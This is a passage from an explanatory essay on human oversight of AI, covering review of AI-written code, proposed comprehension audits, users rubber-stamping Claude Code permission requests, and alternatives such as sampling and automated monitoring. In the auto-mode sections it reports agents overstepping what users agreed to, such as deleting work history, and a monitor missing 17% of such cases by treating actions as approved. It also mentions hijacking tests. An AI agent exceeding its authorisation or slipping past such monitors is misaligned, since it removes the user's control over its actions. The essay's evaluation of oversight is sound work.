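The low share of reversals could also mean that fewer people were looking for faults. Someone can reverse a faulty change only after noticing the fault and tracing it to that change, and a developer may prefer to patch it with another change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old code or new. Reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, and their share of all changes stayed low only because total output rose faster. Neither figure covers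 outages or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

The data are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were worthless. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its staff unlimited access to the tools, so firms with less money or older code may get different results.

### Comprehension audits

A company can't rely on human oversight of its code if nobody understands the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing for this understanding at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible for it, giving them little notice. They would have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can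 fail, without using AI to produce their answers.

The test resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis, except that the team is tested together, and at least one member must be able to answer each important question. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers generally can't do that yet. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap. Individuals would face no punishment, which is meant to prevent the scapegoating that Elish described.

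Auditors would not need to question everyone. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance when they fail to understand only 5% takes 90 audits. Even if 17 audits found no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

Bodkin and colleagues offer an analysis of code reviews in open-source AI projects as evidence of need. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Undetected AI use could explain part of the second drop, as could a general change in how people review code.

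No company has piloted the audits. The main objection is that a team can understand its design well enough to explain it perfectly and still have overlooked a fault. Supporters can answer that a team that doesn't understand its work has little chance of finding the fault. The audits would at least provide evidence for one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, that the overseer knows enough about the system.

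### People who let agents act

AI agents raise a similar problem because they may take hundreds of steps in an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

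Many users have stopped looking at the agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 48% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets the agent run almost any command without asking.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News, summarising Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Another possible explanation is that someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt. Anthropic also cautions that manual approval was the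 default setting, so some of the shift towards automatic approval may only reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove careless review, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

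The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. A person clicking through requests after the automated check would therefore have added almost no protection.

Anthropic benefits from this result because it sells a product that is more useful when it runs without interruptions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose company's database was at stake. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes didn't change. The fall suggests that the arrangement is at fault because the number of requests wears people down.

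### Alternatives to approving every step

Companies and agencies have four main alternatives, which they can combine.

In sampling, a reviewer checks a random selection thoroughly and leaves the rest unchecked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rule for when a company may stop reviewing a kind of task. The company decides what error rate it could accept without review, then divides three by that rate to get the number of consecutive clean checks it needs. For an acceptable rate of 1%, that is 300 checks. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the chance of 300 clean checks in a row would be at most about 5%.

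The mathematics is sound, but the result holds only if the checker notices every error and the system doesn't change. The count would have to start again with a new version of the model. As with the retailer's spot checks, errors outside the sample go uncorrected.

Claude Code's "auto mode", introduced in March 2026 and made the default for many users in August, lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely. Only actions that could do more damage, such as running commands or reaching outside the project, get an extra check. The Swedish breast screening trial is the best evidence that matching review to risk can work, though its radiologists still saw every examination.

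People also seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. This shows that users read plans and respond to them, but not that they catch more dangers, since a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem.

**Automated monitoring with human escalation.** In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must turn to the user. In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions would produce about four false alarms, few enough for a person to examine each one properly.

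The check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to delete its history. Employees or later checks had flagged all 52 cases, so the sample excludes any that went unnoticed.

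In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But without the extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance to hijacking and provides very little evidence about the monitoring. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

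If a person can easily undo a mistake, nobody needs to approve the action beforehand. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, which is why auto mode lets the agent edit them freely. This reasoning doesn't cover deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a password, because neither can be undone. I know of no field study that isolates how much harm reversibility prevents, so the case for relying on it rests mostly on common sense.

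Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on somebody noticing it in time. The Australian government could easily cancel a Robodebt, but it could not give back the years a family had spent paying it or worrying about it.

### What would have happened without a reviewer?

Ordinary records such as override rates aren't enough to show whether human review helped. Inquiries add much more detail, but governments mostly hold them after disasters, so an office where clerks quietly corrected a faulty system's errors for ten years would probably never be the subject of one.

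Records of review can also misstate who did the reviewing. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Even accurate records usually omit what the reviewer saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that many organisations can show that someone overrode a system, but few can reconstruct what that person saw on screen at the time. This is opinion, but it is consistent with the Uber driver cases, in which the company struggled to prove what its review team had contributed.

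The study of 802 developers also had no similar comparison group that kept full human review, because the shift to automated review reached everyone at about the same time. For AI use itself, the researchers could compare developers who had started with those who hadn't, because developers started at different times.

A company could create such a group by randomly choosing some low-risk changes to skip human review. It would then count the faults that appear over the next six months. If 2% of reviewed changes are faulty, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% without review. The company in the study averaged 7,000 changes a month, so it could fill both groups in about four months using a quarter of its changes.

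A benefits agency can't so easily withhold review from people who may lose their income. It could instead have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's proposal or the first official's decision. The agency could then look for mistakes in the cases where the officials disagreed, though it would still have to find out which official was right.
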